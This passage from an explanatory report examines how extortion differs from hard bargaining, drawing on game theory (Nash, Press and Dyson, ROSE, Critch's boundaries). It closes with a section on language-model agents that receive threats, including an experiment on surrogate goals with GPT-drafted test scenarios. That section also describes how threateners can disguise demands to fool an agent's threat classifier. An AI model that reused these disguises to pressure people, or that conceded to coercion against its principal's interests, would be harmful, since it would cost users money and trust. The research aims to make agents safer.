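Nesov tried another definition, in which a blackmail victim is someone who wishes the situation were not happening and whose best response is whatever makes it least likely to arise, even if that response leaves him worse off once it has. Armstrong objected that this also describes the blackmailer, since someone who threatens nuclear war commits himself to a terrible act to make his victim less likely to resist. Nesov answered that the blackmailer can still decide not to blackmail anyone, while his victim can only make the threat less likely. That distinguishes them if we begin before the threat. But if a negotiator threatens a kidnapper,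 beginning before that threat makes the kidnapper the victim.

### Ordinary deterrence

The purse example suggests that the known-refusal test will also misclassify ordinary deterrence. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 by seizing an asset, and the defender threatens to punish the seizure by inflicting a loss of 8. The defender would also lose something by punishing the attacker, and would not get the asset back.

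| What the defender expects | What happens | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker responds to punishment | She threatens him and he stays away | 0 |
| The attacker ignores punishment | She makes no threat and he takes the asset | 5 |
| The attacker responds, but she is wrong | She threatens him, he takes the asset and she punishes him | −3 |

The attacker would gain 5 if the defender knew in advance that he would ignore punishment, but he gets nothing if she expects him to respond, so she is extorting him under the known-refusal test. The unresponsive-target test gives the same result. She would have no reason to punish an attacker whom punishment could not influence, so his default is to keep the 5, and both options she gives him are worse.

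The result changes if punishing the attacker would recover the asset. The defender would then punish even an attacker who ignored incentives, so a reputation for ignoring them would not help the attacker. Under these tests, a defender's threat therefore counts as extortion if the defender can only hurt the attacker afterwards, but not if the defender can take the asset back by force. That is a strange distinction, since nuclear deterrence usually relies on the power to hurt.

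The working definition of extortion avoids this result only if staying away from somebody else's property does not count as a "concession". Whether it counts as one depends on who owns the property, or at least who held it before.

A definition of extortion that includes deterrence correctly identifies threats that a selfish target would want to be known for ignoring. But an AI agent built to ignore everything the definition covers would also ignore fines, prison and the threat of retaliation for theft. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's definition worried about this, since building a prison and putting him in it was surely not the default. He could amend the rule by listing organisations whose threats he would obey, but he found this ugly and did not know which ones to list.

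FAWS, another participant, had encountered the same problem when trying to define blackmail from payoffs alone. On that definition, roughly, a proposer makes an offer when each side will do something it would rather not do in return for something it wants more. He makes a threat when, if refused, he would do something that hurts both sides. Eugine Nier noticed that this makes punishing a crime a form of blackmail. FAWS suggested calling all such proposals threats and reserving "blackmail" for threats that social conventions do not legitimise. As Nier observed, this explains the default in terms of social conventions, so the definition still depends on a default.

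A more formal proposal from the same discussion has the same difficulty. It applies to games with only one Nash equilibrium, in which one player makes a credible threat and the other, who has made no earlier commitment, responds as well as he can. The threatener is "too pushy" if her threat leaves her better off and him worse off than in the equilibrium. Without threats, Alice does not press and Bob does not pay, so each has $10,000. Alice's threat gives her $11,000 and leaves Bob with $9,000, so she is too pushy. But in the deterrence case, without threats, the attacker takes the asset and the defender does nothing, so a defender who deters the attack with a threat is also too pushy.

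This version is precise, because its baseline is the equilibrium of the game without threats, but it gives no answer for haggling, where there are many equilibria. If both sides name a price and trade only when the prices match, any price between $10 and $20 is an equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its price alone.

We could instead ask whether a whole community would gain if all its members were known to refuse. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's definition thought that people who blackmail one another end up poorer over time than people who deter blackmail. Nobody would waste money on buttons if everyone ignored threats like Alice's, whereas ignoring the threat of punishment for theft would force people to spend more on locks and guards, and property would often be damaged when it was stolen. This comparison separates extortion from deterrence without needing a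 default for each target. However, it requires a way to add up different people's gains and losses, and it would justify a theft whenever the thief valued the goods enough. Most people would want some prior account of ownership to rule that out.

### How onlookers react

The known-refusal test assumes that a threatener leaves known refusers alone. Armstrong's 2020 argument in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives a reason why she might not. An extorter who punishes one target frightens the rest, while a negotiator who wrecks one deal puts other partners off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also treats such signals to others as a difference between extortion and bargaining. Armstrong works out how the effect varies with the number of people on each side:

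| Possible threateners | Possible targets | Extortion | Brinksmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | No best way to behave | Essentially the same as extortion |
| One | Many | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many | One | The target has good reason to resist | Even less effective |
| Many | Many | Hard to predict, with several fairly stable outcomes | Ineffective |

His example of one target facing many threateners is a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. If the government gives in, other terrorists will make threats too, whereas each terrorist has no other governments to impress by carrying out his threat.

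A reader asked for a clearer definition of extortion, without which the argument would collapse. Someone replied in the discussion that a threatener is an extorter if she would find it worthwhile to threaten a particular target even if she knew for certain that he would refuse and that she would have to carry out the threat at a loss. She would do so to warn others.

The criterion from the 2020 discussion conflicts with the known-refusal test. Suppose Alice has twenty targets, each with his own button, and everyone knows that Bob will refuse. If she presses Bob's button, she loses $500, but the other nineteen each pay her $1,000, leaving her $18,500 ahead. If she spares him, the others decide that her threats are empty and she gets nothing, so she presses it. Bob ends with nothing, when he could have kept $9,000 by paying, so his reputation for refusing has made him worse off. The known-refusal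 test therefore classifies her demand as trade, while the 2020 criterion makes it a clear case of extortion. If Bob is her only target, the known-refusal test classifies the demand as extortion and the 2020 criterion does not, because she would gain nothing by threatening someone certain to refuse.

We can repair the known-refusal test by asking what would happen if all twenty targets were known to refuse. Alice would leave them alone and each would keep $10,000, so her demand again counts as extortion. But if all of a baker's customers were known to refuse any price much above his costs, he would have to lower his prices, and they would gain too. To avoid calling him an extorter, we have to define refusing as going without bread, which causes the same problem with threats that carry a small reward. The repaired test still needs a baseline for the threat that comes with $201 for a bicycle,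 though not for Alice's plain threat.

The 2020 criterion is hard to apply to dominant buyers such as Walmart, which, according to one reply, is an extorter when it accepts a small loss to gain a reputation for toughness. The reader then asked how that fitted with Armstrong's claim that a reputation for wrecking deals is useless. The answer was that people can avoid a negotiator with such a reputation, whereas extortion works because they can't avoid dealing with the extorter.

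That answer makes the distinction depend on whether the supplier can walk away, which again requires a baseline. A supplier with other customers can treat Walmart's price as a poor offer and decline it. If a supplier depends on Walmart, we can't say whether it is free to leave until we choose its default, which could be its present business or its position if Walmart had never bought from it.

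## Disagreement points and extortion in game theory

Bargaining theorists need to know what payoffs each side would receive if talks failed, which they call the disagreement point. They can calculate exactly how much money depends on this baseline, but someone still has to choose it.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two rational people would share the benefits of cooperating when they could cooperate in more than one way. He took the outcome without cooperation as given and measured each person's gain from there. He then required four things of a solution:

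- no other available agreement would be better for both people;
- the solution does not depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction;
- if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally;
- if some of the other possible agreements disappear, the solution stays the same.

The only rule that meets all four requirements is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. To prove this, Nash rescales the units so that this agreement gives each person a gain of 1. No other agreement can then give them a total of more than 2, because a lottery between that agreement and the first one could produce a larger product. All the possible agreements therefore fit inside a square that treats the two people alike, in which a gain of 1 each is the best equal division. The first and third requirements select that point for the whole square.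 The fourth requirement means it is still the solution when we remove the parts of the square that were never available.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. Because each man's units are arbitrary, the figures do not show that Bill got the better deal.

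When people can pay each other and value money in direct proportion to its amount, the rule simplifies to giving each the same profit. If the disagreement point is no sale, Bob and the owner of the first edition split the $900 gain equally, so the price is $1,050.

Nash limited this theory to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, which excludes the case of Alice and her button. If we ignore the button and apply the theory anyway, the disagreement point is $10,000 each. Alice then has nothing to sell, so no money changes hands.

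### Letting each side choose a threat

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) describe the result as a two-stage process. First, each side declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The two sides then agree on the best joint outcome and fairly share the gains relative to that point. The theory assumes that the threats are binding.

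Bob has no threat of his own, so only Alice has a choice to make. If she commits to pressing the button, disagreement leaves her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If they agree, they keep the full $20,000, which is $10,500 more. They split that surplus equally, so each gets $5,250 on top of their disagreement payoff. Alice ends with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250.

The following table adds a third possible disagreement point, the least that each person can be sure of keeping whatever the other does:

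| Disagreement point | Alice's payoff there | Bob's payoff there | Gain from agreeing | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice carries out her threat | $9,500 | $0 | $10,500 | $14,750 | $5,250 |
| The least each can be sure of | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

The choice between the first two rows moves $4,750 from Bob to Alice. The third row is slightly better still for Alice because it counts the damage she could do to Bob but not the $500 it would cost her.

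If Alice and Bob can transfer money to each other, Alice's final share is half of the total plus half of the difference between her disagreement payoff and Bob's. She therefore wants a threat that maximizes this difference, and Bob wants one that minimizes it. Kohlberg and Neyman credit the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with this way of stating Nash's solution. Under this solution, Alice can collect half of the amount by which her threat would hurt Bob more than it would hurt her.

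This bears on whether a threat must hurt its target more than the person making it, as Baumann thought and Schelling and Slantchev denied. Suppose the button would destroy all of Alice's money as well as Bob's. Disagreement would then leave both with nothing, so they split the $20,000 equally and Alice gains nothing from her threat, even though Nash's theory assumes she would carry it out. But in that theory she can commit only to the threat and must still bargain over the price. If she could also commit to a price of $1,000, Bob would pay it, as Schelling's side implies.

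Bob can improve his position by getting his own button. Suppose it would destroy $4,000 of Alice's money at no cost to him. If both carry out their threats, she is left with $5,500 and he is left with nothing. Agreeing would then save them $14,500, so she ends with $12,750 and he ends with $7,250. His button is worth $2,000 to him even though nobody presses it. Under this theory, both have a reason to keep acquiring better weapons.

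The two theories correspond to a distinction that Harsanyi and Selten drew in 1972, quoted in Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011). In bargaining with fixed threats, the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement. In bargaining with variable threats, each side can choose a form of retaliation and commit to it. Whether Alice's case has fixed or variable threats depends on whether she can commit. That is a question of fact, and the answer determines what Alice can get. It doesn't settle which baseline is right, because Bob may still want to know whether he should let her have it.

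Kohlberg and Neyman mostly use the theory in the first way, to estimate what the power to do harm is worth. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves. The regulator's position is worth 25% of total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%. Punishment reduces these figures. If a single regulator expects a penalty equal to half of the lost output for withholding approval without good reason, the value of the position falls from 25% to about 6%. Kohlberg and Neyman present such numbers as a measure of how tempting it is to demand bribes.

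Kalai and Kalai, by contrast, address much of their discussion to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome. Their "coco value" (short for cooperative-competitive) splits a game into two parts. In the first, the players act as a team and share the largest possible total equally. In the second, they compete over who could outdo the other, and the weaker player compensates the stronger. In one of their examples, a player can either do nothing, which leaves both with $0, or sacrifice $1 to give the other $3. Under the coco value, she makes the sacrifice and the other player pays her $2, so each ends up with $1.

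That is an attractive way to arrange a favour, but the coco value doesn't distinguish withholding a benefit from threatening a harm. For two players who can pay each other, it gives the same result as Nash's theory of threats, so an arbitrator who followed it would award Alice $4,750 for owning a button.

The assumption that threats are binding also needs defending, since Alice would rather not press the button once talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter.

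### Extortion as the best commitment

Nash's players commit to threats and then bargain over the terms. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) lets players commit to the terms as well. They commit one after another, in an order set by the circumstances, and cannot break their commitments. Each player can make his action depend on the actions of those who commit after him. The paper suggests that this model suits software agents, since an agent that nobody can reprogram while it is running is in effect committed to its specification.

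In this paper, an extortion is a set of commitments, one for each player, in which every player's commitment is the best available given the commitments already made. To find one, we start with the last player to commit and keep only the combinations in which he does as well as he can. Among those, we keep the combinations that are best for the player before him, and continue back to the first player.

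One of the paper's examples has two players. Row chooses top or bottom, and Column chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If Row moves first and Column responds, Row plays top, Column plays left, and each gets 2. Column can get 3 instead by committing, before Row moves, to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom. The threat lowers his payoff by 1 and raises hers by 1. She never has to carry it out, which would have lowered her payoff by 2.

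This looks like extortion in the ordinary sense, but the definition covers much more. Suppose Bob can pay $1,000 for the first edition or pay nothing, and the owner can hand it over or keep it. The owner would most like to take the money and keep the book, but no threat could make Bob agree to that. The owner's next best outcome is a sale, which he can secure by committing to hand over the book if and only if Bob pays. By the paper's definition, this is extortion, even though it is an ordinary offer to sell.

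Harrenstein and colleagues describe each player's part in an extortion as one promise of what he will do if the others act as he wants, and a number of threats of what he will do if they act in any other way. By this usage, the bookseller threatens Bob with keeping his own book. The paper proves that an extortion exists in every game in which the players have a finite number of commitments to choose from, whatever order they commit in. A definition that covers every such game cannot help an agent decide which demands to refuse, and the paper does not offer it for that purpose. The paper's theory is about how to use commitment, and it needs no baseline because it does not distinguish threats from offers.

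The outcome depends heavily on who has the right to commit first. In a two-player game with conditional commitments, going first never makes a player worse off. If Alice goes first and Bob can pay any sum, she can demand $9,999, since he would still have a dollar more than if he refused. If Bob goes first, he can commit to paying nothing. Nash's $4,750 lies between these results because in his theory neither side can impose a price.

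The advantage of going first can disappear when there is a third player. In another of the paper's games, two players with identical interests want a different outcome from the third. If a certain member of the pair commits first, the third player can force both of them to accept a payoff of 1 instead of 2. If that member commits last and his ally commits first, the pair can threaten the third player and get 2 each.

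### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

William Press and Freeman Dyson gave "extortion" a more specific meaning in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). In each round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The same players play many rounds, and each cares about their average payoff.

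Press and Dyson found strategies that can hold the two players' average payoffs in a fixed relationship, whatever the opponent does. An extortionate strategy ensures that the extorter's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain. If the multiple is 3, then:

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. One strategy that produces this result is as follows:

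| Previous round | Payoffs (extorter, opponent) | Extorter's gain over 1, minus three times the opponent's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22 in 26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13 in 26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 in 26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show why the strategy works. After the extorter cooperates, its chance of cooperating again falls from 1 by 4/26 or 13/26. After it defects, the chance rises from 0 by 7/26 or stays at 0. These changes are proportional to the numbers in the third column. In a long game, the rises and falls must cancel out, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The numbers in the third column must therefore also average zero, which means that the extorter gains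 three times as much as its opponent.

If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and defects in the rest. The opponent then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extorter averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Compared with the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the opponent gains about 0.91 and the extorter about 2.73, which is three times as much, as the rule requires. The opponent can do no better against this strategy, and any change in his play that raises his own average raises the extorter's by three times as much. If he always defects instead, the extorter soon stops cooperating, and both end up with an average of 1.

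Whether this counts as extortion depends on the baseline. Press and Dyson measure gains from mutual defection. By that baseline, an opponent who refuses to cooperate is no worse off and one who cooperates gains 0.91, so the extorter is making an ungenerous offer. If the baseline is mutual cooperation, the opponent falls from 3 to 1.91 by giving in and to 1 by refusing. The extorter gets more than 3 if the opponent gives in and less than 3 if the opponent refuses, so the case meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion. The formula and the name "extortion" seem to rely on different baselines, and we can't tell from the payoffs which one the opponent was entitled to expect.

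Changing the reference point in the formula changes how the strategy behaves. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin later studied "generous" strategies, whose formula uses the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 as the reference point. When the players' average payoffs fall short of 3, a generous player bears the larger share of the shortfall.

Press and Dyson also distinguished two kinds of opponent. One who simply adjusts his play to raise his score will learn to cooperate, which raises the extorter's score too. An opponent who realises what the extorter is doing faces something more like the ultimatum game, and may refuse an unequal division in the hope of getting better terms. But refusing helps him only if the extorter can change its strategy in response; otherwise he loses 0.91 a round and gains nothing.

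### Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

Some writers on decision theory have tried to design a bargaining solution that Alice could not exploit by building a bigger button. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces the difficulty to the contests behind the coco value, in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other side's, so lowering the opponent's utility counts as much as raising one's own.

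One remedy is to replace those contests with ordinary self-interested play. The disagreement point could be a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which each player receives a suggested action based on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion. Pressing the button costs Alice $500 whatever Bob does, so no correlated equilibrium includes it. Bob likewise loses money by paying her for nothing, so disagreement leaves each of them with $10,000. But many games have more than one correlated equilibrium. Two people haggling over a price can still disagree about the baseline, because each can propose the equilibrium that suits them best.

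The pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as a more threat-resistant alternative. Its simplest case, in which one person can act and the other can only pay, doesn't require choosing among equilibria. The person who can act gets exactly what she could have obtained by doing what was best for herself and ignoring the payer, who keeps the rest. Alice could have had $10,000 by leaving the button alone, so she gets $10,000 and gains nothing from her threat.

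Diffractor argues that, in this simple setting, only this solution meets a short list of reasonable requirements, including immunity to threats. For two players who can both act, the method averages over which of them takes the initiative. A version for larger groups replaced an earlier attempt that could leave a player with less than he could have secured alone. One theorem is that giving each player a button that destroys some of another player's utility changes no one's payoff, however powerful or unequal the buttons are.

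This immunity also leaves sellers with no profit. The owner of the first edition can keep the book, which is worth $600 to him, or hand it over. The simple rule gives him $600 and Bob the whole $900 gain. A reader made the same objection with the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. The loaf is now worth almost nothing to him, so he gets about a cent for it. If he negotiates before baking, he can at least recover the dollar he would spend on ingredients. As with Alice's early timer, the result depends on the starting date we choose.

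The rule protects Bob from Alice by ignoring what she could do purely to pressure him. But it also ignores a seller's holding out for a better price, since that too is done purely to pressure the buyer.

Under ROSE, people who would benefit from doing harm also get paid. If Alice enjoys pressing the button so much that she would end up $100 better off after costs, Bob owes her $100 to leave it alone. One reader thought this entirely reasonable, because a person who gives up a profitable action should be compensated. But it still gives people an incentive to become sadists, though a much smaller one than under Nash's theory, where Alice would collect $5,050. Diffractor acknowledged that threats of this general kind remained a problem, partly because it is hard to distinguish making a conditional threat from withholding a conditional reward.

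Deterrence raises the opposite concern. If buttons that only destroy don't affect anyone's payoff, then a defender whose only protection is the power to punish an attacker gains nothing from that power. A reader similarly objected that someone who can defend his gold should not have to bargain as if he couldn't.

Finally, ROSE can give several answers when two people are dividing a fixed set of gains, and each person will prefer a different one. Diffractor suggested that they bargain over the answers, and then over whatever disagreement remained, so that each round would leave less to argue about. He had not proved that this would work, and he had no argument that rational agents would arrive at ROSE. If Alice follows Nash's theory and Bob follows ROSE, she will set her timer, he will refuse to pay, and he will lose his $10,000.

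### Boundaries as the disagreement point

In a series of posts that began in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed basing the disagreement point on the boundaries between agents. By boundaries he meant whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a country's border. Utility functions describe what agents want but not where one agent ends and another begins, and Critch argued that game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of boundaries. If agents cannot agree, the natural fallback is for each to stay on its own side of the boundary.

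Combined with an equal division of the gains, this gives the expected answers for both Alice and the bookseller. Alice's button reaches across a boundary to destroy something of Bob's, so the disagreement point is $10,000 each and she gets nothing. The owner crosses no boundary by keeping his book. No sale is the disagreement point, and the price is $1,050. The three approaches compare as follows:

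| Approach | Payment to Alice | Payment to an Alice who enjoys pressing the button | Price of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's theory with chosen threats | $4,750 | $5,050 | $1,050 |
| ROSE, simplest case | $0 | $100 | $600 |
| Boundaries with an equal division | $0 | $0 | $1,050 |

Boundaries also help with deterrence. Seizing somebody else's asset crosses a boundary, so the defender still has the asset at the disagreement point. If the defender threatens to punish the attacker only for crossing the boundary, an attacker who stays away is no worse off than at the disagreement point.

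These results assume that everyone can see where the boundaries are and who owns what is inside them. A membrane or a skin is physical, but Bob's $10,000 is probably an entry in a bank's records, and it is his because of law and custom. Two governments that claim the same valley will draw the border in different places. A man who plays loud music and offers to stop for a fee has crossed his neighbour's boundary if it includes the quiet in her house. Otherwise, he is offering to sell her quiet. Boundaries are even harder to draw for software, since an AI agent may run on someone else's computer, alongside copies of itself.

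A test based on boundaries also gives a debatable answer about rescue. A passer-by who leaves a swimmer to drown crosses no boundary, so his demand for $1,000 to throw a rope would count as an offer, even if he owes the swimmer a rescue. Blackmail over a secret is a similar case. The blackmailer may have learned the secret without intruding on anyone, and whether revealing it would cross the victim's boundary depends on what privacy the victim is entitled to.

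## Threats by and against language-model agents

Companies increasingly let language models read email, spend money and send messages on a user's behalf. Such an agent may receive a threat aimed at its user or make one itself. In both cases it has to tell a threat from a hard bargain, working from ordinary prose that doesn't specify the payoffs or the baseline.

### Two ways to misread a proposal

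Suppose Bob's agent refuses whatever it classifies as extortion and accepts any other proposal that is better for Bob than the stated alternative. It can then mistake a bookseller's hard bargain for a threat and refuse it, or mistake Alice's threat for an offer and pay her.

If the agent receives 95 good offers in a year, each worth $500 to Bob, and rejects one in ten of them as extortion, he loses about $4,750. If it also receives five demands like Alice's and misses one, he loses $1,000. False alarms cost him more that year, but missed threats also affect how many demands arrive the next year. Alice makes a profit only if more than a third of her targets pay, so she loses money if agents miss one threat in five. If they miss half, more people like her will start making demands.

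The average error rate also understates how vulnerable the agent is, because people who make threats can choose how to present them. Alice can start the timer before she mentions money, add a small reward, or blame the wiring. If one of these disguises fools the agent half the time, she will always use it. A developer should therefore judge the agent by its error rate on the disguise it handles worst.

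Even if an agent classifies every proposal correctly, Bob loses $10,000 when it refuses Alice's threat if she has already committed to pressing the button. Surrogate goals are meant to prevent this kind of loss.

### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal, the person an agent acts for, gives the agent so that threateners will aim at something harmless. Baumann proposed the idea in 2017, and Clifton's research agenda took it up. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, carried out what they believe is the first experiment on it. In their example, Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. A surrogate goal would change the situation as follows:

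1. Bob picks an action that costs Alice as much as the advertisements but does him no harm, such as burning $100 of her own money.
2. He tells his agent to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on the advertisements. If it would give in to the second six times in ten, it should give in to the first six times in ten.
3. Alice finds out about this instruction and believes it. She can now threaten to burn the money and expect the same chance of success.
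4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have done before. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she burns her money and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and be worth $300 to Alice, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000 in lost business, and that she always carries out her threats:

| Alice threatens to | Chance that the agent gives in | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
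|---|---|---|---|
| Buy hostile advertisements | 60% | $140 | $580 |
| Burn $100 | 60% | $140 | $180 |

Bob is $400 better off on average and Alice is no worse off. Game theorists use the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change in agents' instructions that is sure to leave nobody worse off. Committing the agent to refuse all threats would instead cost Alice her $140, which gives her a reason to commit first. But the surrogate goal does nothing about Bob's remaining $180, because he still gives up the market as often as before.

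Alice also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both bring her $140. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in when she threatens the advertisements. If it gave in 55% of the time, that threat would bring her only $120, so she would switch to the harmless one. But if Alice has never heard of surrogate goals, she will threaten the advertisements anyway, and the agent will refuse more often than Bob wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version in which the agent responds equally to both threats, partly because they expected it to be harder to achieve.

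The third step depends on credibility. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like his agent to refuse, because the fire won't hurt him. But if Alice suspects that the agent will refuse, she goes back to the advertisements. Bob therefore has to commit himself to giving in to a harmless threat, whereas targets of extortion usually want to commit themselves to refusing.

The two threats must also have the same downsides for Alice in every respect. To explain the idea to a model, the researchers used a more extreme case, in which someone could either hire an assassin for $50,000 or burn $50,000, and they assumed that this person had no fear of the police. Most people would fear the police, so for them burning the money is the less risky threat, and some who would never hire an assassin might try it.

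### The experiment

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios. People reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent firm called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. David knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumours about him. Depending on the version, ScamCo threatens either to spread the rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model had to choose between giving in and ignoring the threat.

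Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- a simple prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that the model answers a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat;
- a three-step method, in which the model first decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten text;
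- the same three steps, with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step is a separate conversation. The model sees only the rewritten threat in the last step, because it might be less likely to give in if it could see that the threatened fire is harmless.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, training it on about two thirds of the scenarios and testing it on the rest.

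For each scenario, the researchers ran the model 20 times with each threat to estimate how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with the new goal and to the ordinary threat without that goal. They squared the difference between the two rates, subtracted the amount expected from chance alone, and averaged the results over the scenarios. If a model gives in to the rumours 12 times out of 20 and to the fire 10 times out of 20, the squared difference is 0.01. Chance alone would be expected to produce about 0.026 with samples of this size, so the corrected figure is slightly below zero. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about three percentage points between the two rates.

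The main results were as follows:

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change when money might burn but nobody makes a threat | Scores on general ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5%, or more than 10% if the model could not reason in writing first | Much lower for Claude 3 Opus, unchanged for GPT-4 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% | Little or no change |
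| Three steps | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model | Little or no change |

The third column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which banknotes are at risk from accidents or from people who meant to burn them. Bob doesn't want an agent that wastes his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and performed well on pointless threats. The simple prompt did badly on ordinary threats and had mixed results on pointless ones. The researchers favour the three-step method because it has smaller side effects. However, it failed with GPT-3.5, which so often refused to rewrite threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

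These results measure consistency and are little evidence of good judgement. In early trials, some models almost never gave in, so getting them to treat all threats alike would have been trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore silly threats and always give in to highly effective ones. They got a model to treat two threats alike, but its response to the first was partly due to their instructions.

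The three models also date from early 2024 or before, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable systems, so the results don't show how current models behave. A newer model might be less easily swayed by a threat to bake pizzas and quicker to identify a threat to burn money as one it can ignore. The case for hiding the original threat from the final step still applies to newer models, although their rates may differ from those measured.

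Nobody in the experiment played Alice, so it did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat, the step that would protect Bob.

### What counted as a threat

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an ordinary threat as an act that harms the principal and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. This is close to the working definition of extortion. The definitions in their instructions to the models are looser. One instruction equates a coercive threat with extortion and describes it as one agent intimidating another to gain something. Another defines a threat as a promise to cause harm if demands aren't met, and classifies harm without a demand as just an attack. The second instruction separates coercion from brute force, as Schelling did, but neither gives a baseline for judging harm.

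Without a baseline, hard bargains can count as threats. The models' examples of effective threats, which they should give in to, include an employee who will resign and take her inside knowledge to a rival company unless she gets a reasonable raise, and a competitor who will open a shop in the same city unless he gets a 15% discount. The employee may have a better job waiting, and the competitor may expect to profit from his shop. If so, neither is extorting anyone under the working definition, because each would gain from the threatened act even if the threat could not influence the target.

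In one of the longer examples, an airline will cancel a route from Miami unless the airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. Cancelling would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million a year. The demand meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion if the default is that the flights continue at the present fees. But if the airline and the airport have no agreement by default, the lower fee is the price of getting the flights. The researchers filed the scenario under "adversarial negotiation" and labelled the airline's proposal a threat.

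In another of the threat scenarios, a crime syndicate threatens to drive a resident from her home unless she stops helping the police. There is also one in which the American government threatens to impose sanctions on an exporter unless it stops operating in certain countries. Most people would want an agent to treat these two demands differently.

The loose labels matter little in this experiment, which only tests whether a model responds the same way to two versions of a demand. If a developer used the labels to train an agent to refuse threats, the agent might ignore sanctions and lose good employees.

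### Whether the agent still has to recognise a threat

Oesterheld and colleagues say that surrogate goals do not require us to assess the underlying bargaining position, meaning whether Alice is likely to make a threat or ought to make one. If Bob instead paid her in advance not to threaten him, he would have to guess what she would do without the payment to decide how much to offer.

With a surrogate goal, Bob does not have to decide what is fair, because his agent responds to the airline's threat to burn money just as it would have responded to the ordinary threat. If it would have conceded too much to the ordinary threat, it will concede just as much to this one. The surrogate goal therefore does not depend on the agent's view of the baseline or correct it.

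The agent still has to recognise a threat. In the first of the three steps, the model decides whether the text contains a coercive threat, whether it involves burning banknotes, and whether the notes belong to the threatener. Burning money was a clever choice because people seldom do it, and someone who attaches a demand to it is usually making a threat.

Even this case can be ambiguous. Suppose an artist says she will burn $1,000 on stage unless Bob sponsors a different show. If she had planned the performance before she heard of Bob, she is offering to cancel something that doesn't affect him, and his agent should ignore her. If she planned it because his agent is known to dislike such fires, she is making the surrogate threat, and the agent is supposed to take it seriously. Her message could be the same in both cases, so the agent has to know what she would have done if she had no chance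 of getting Bob's money.

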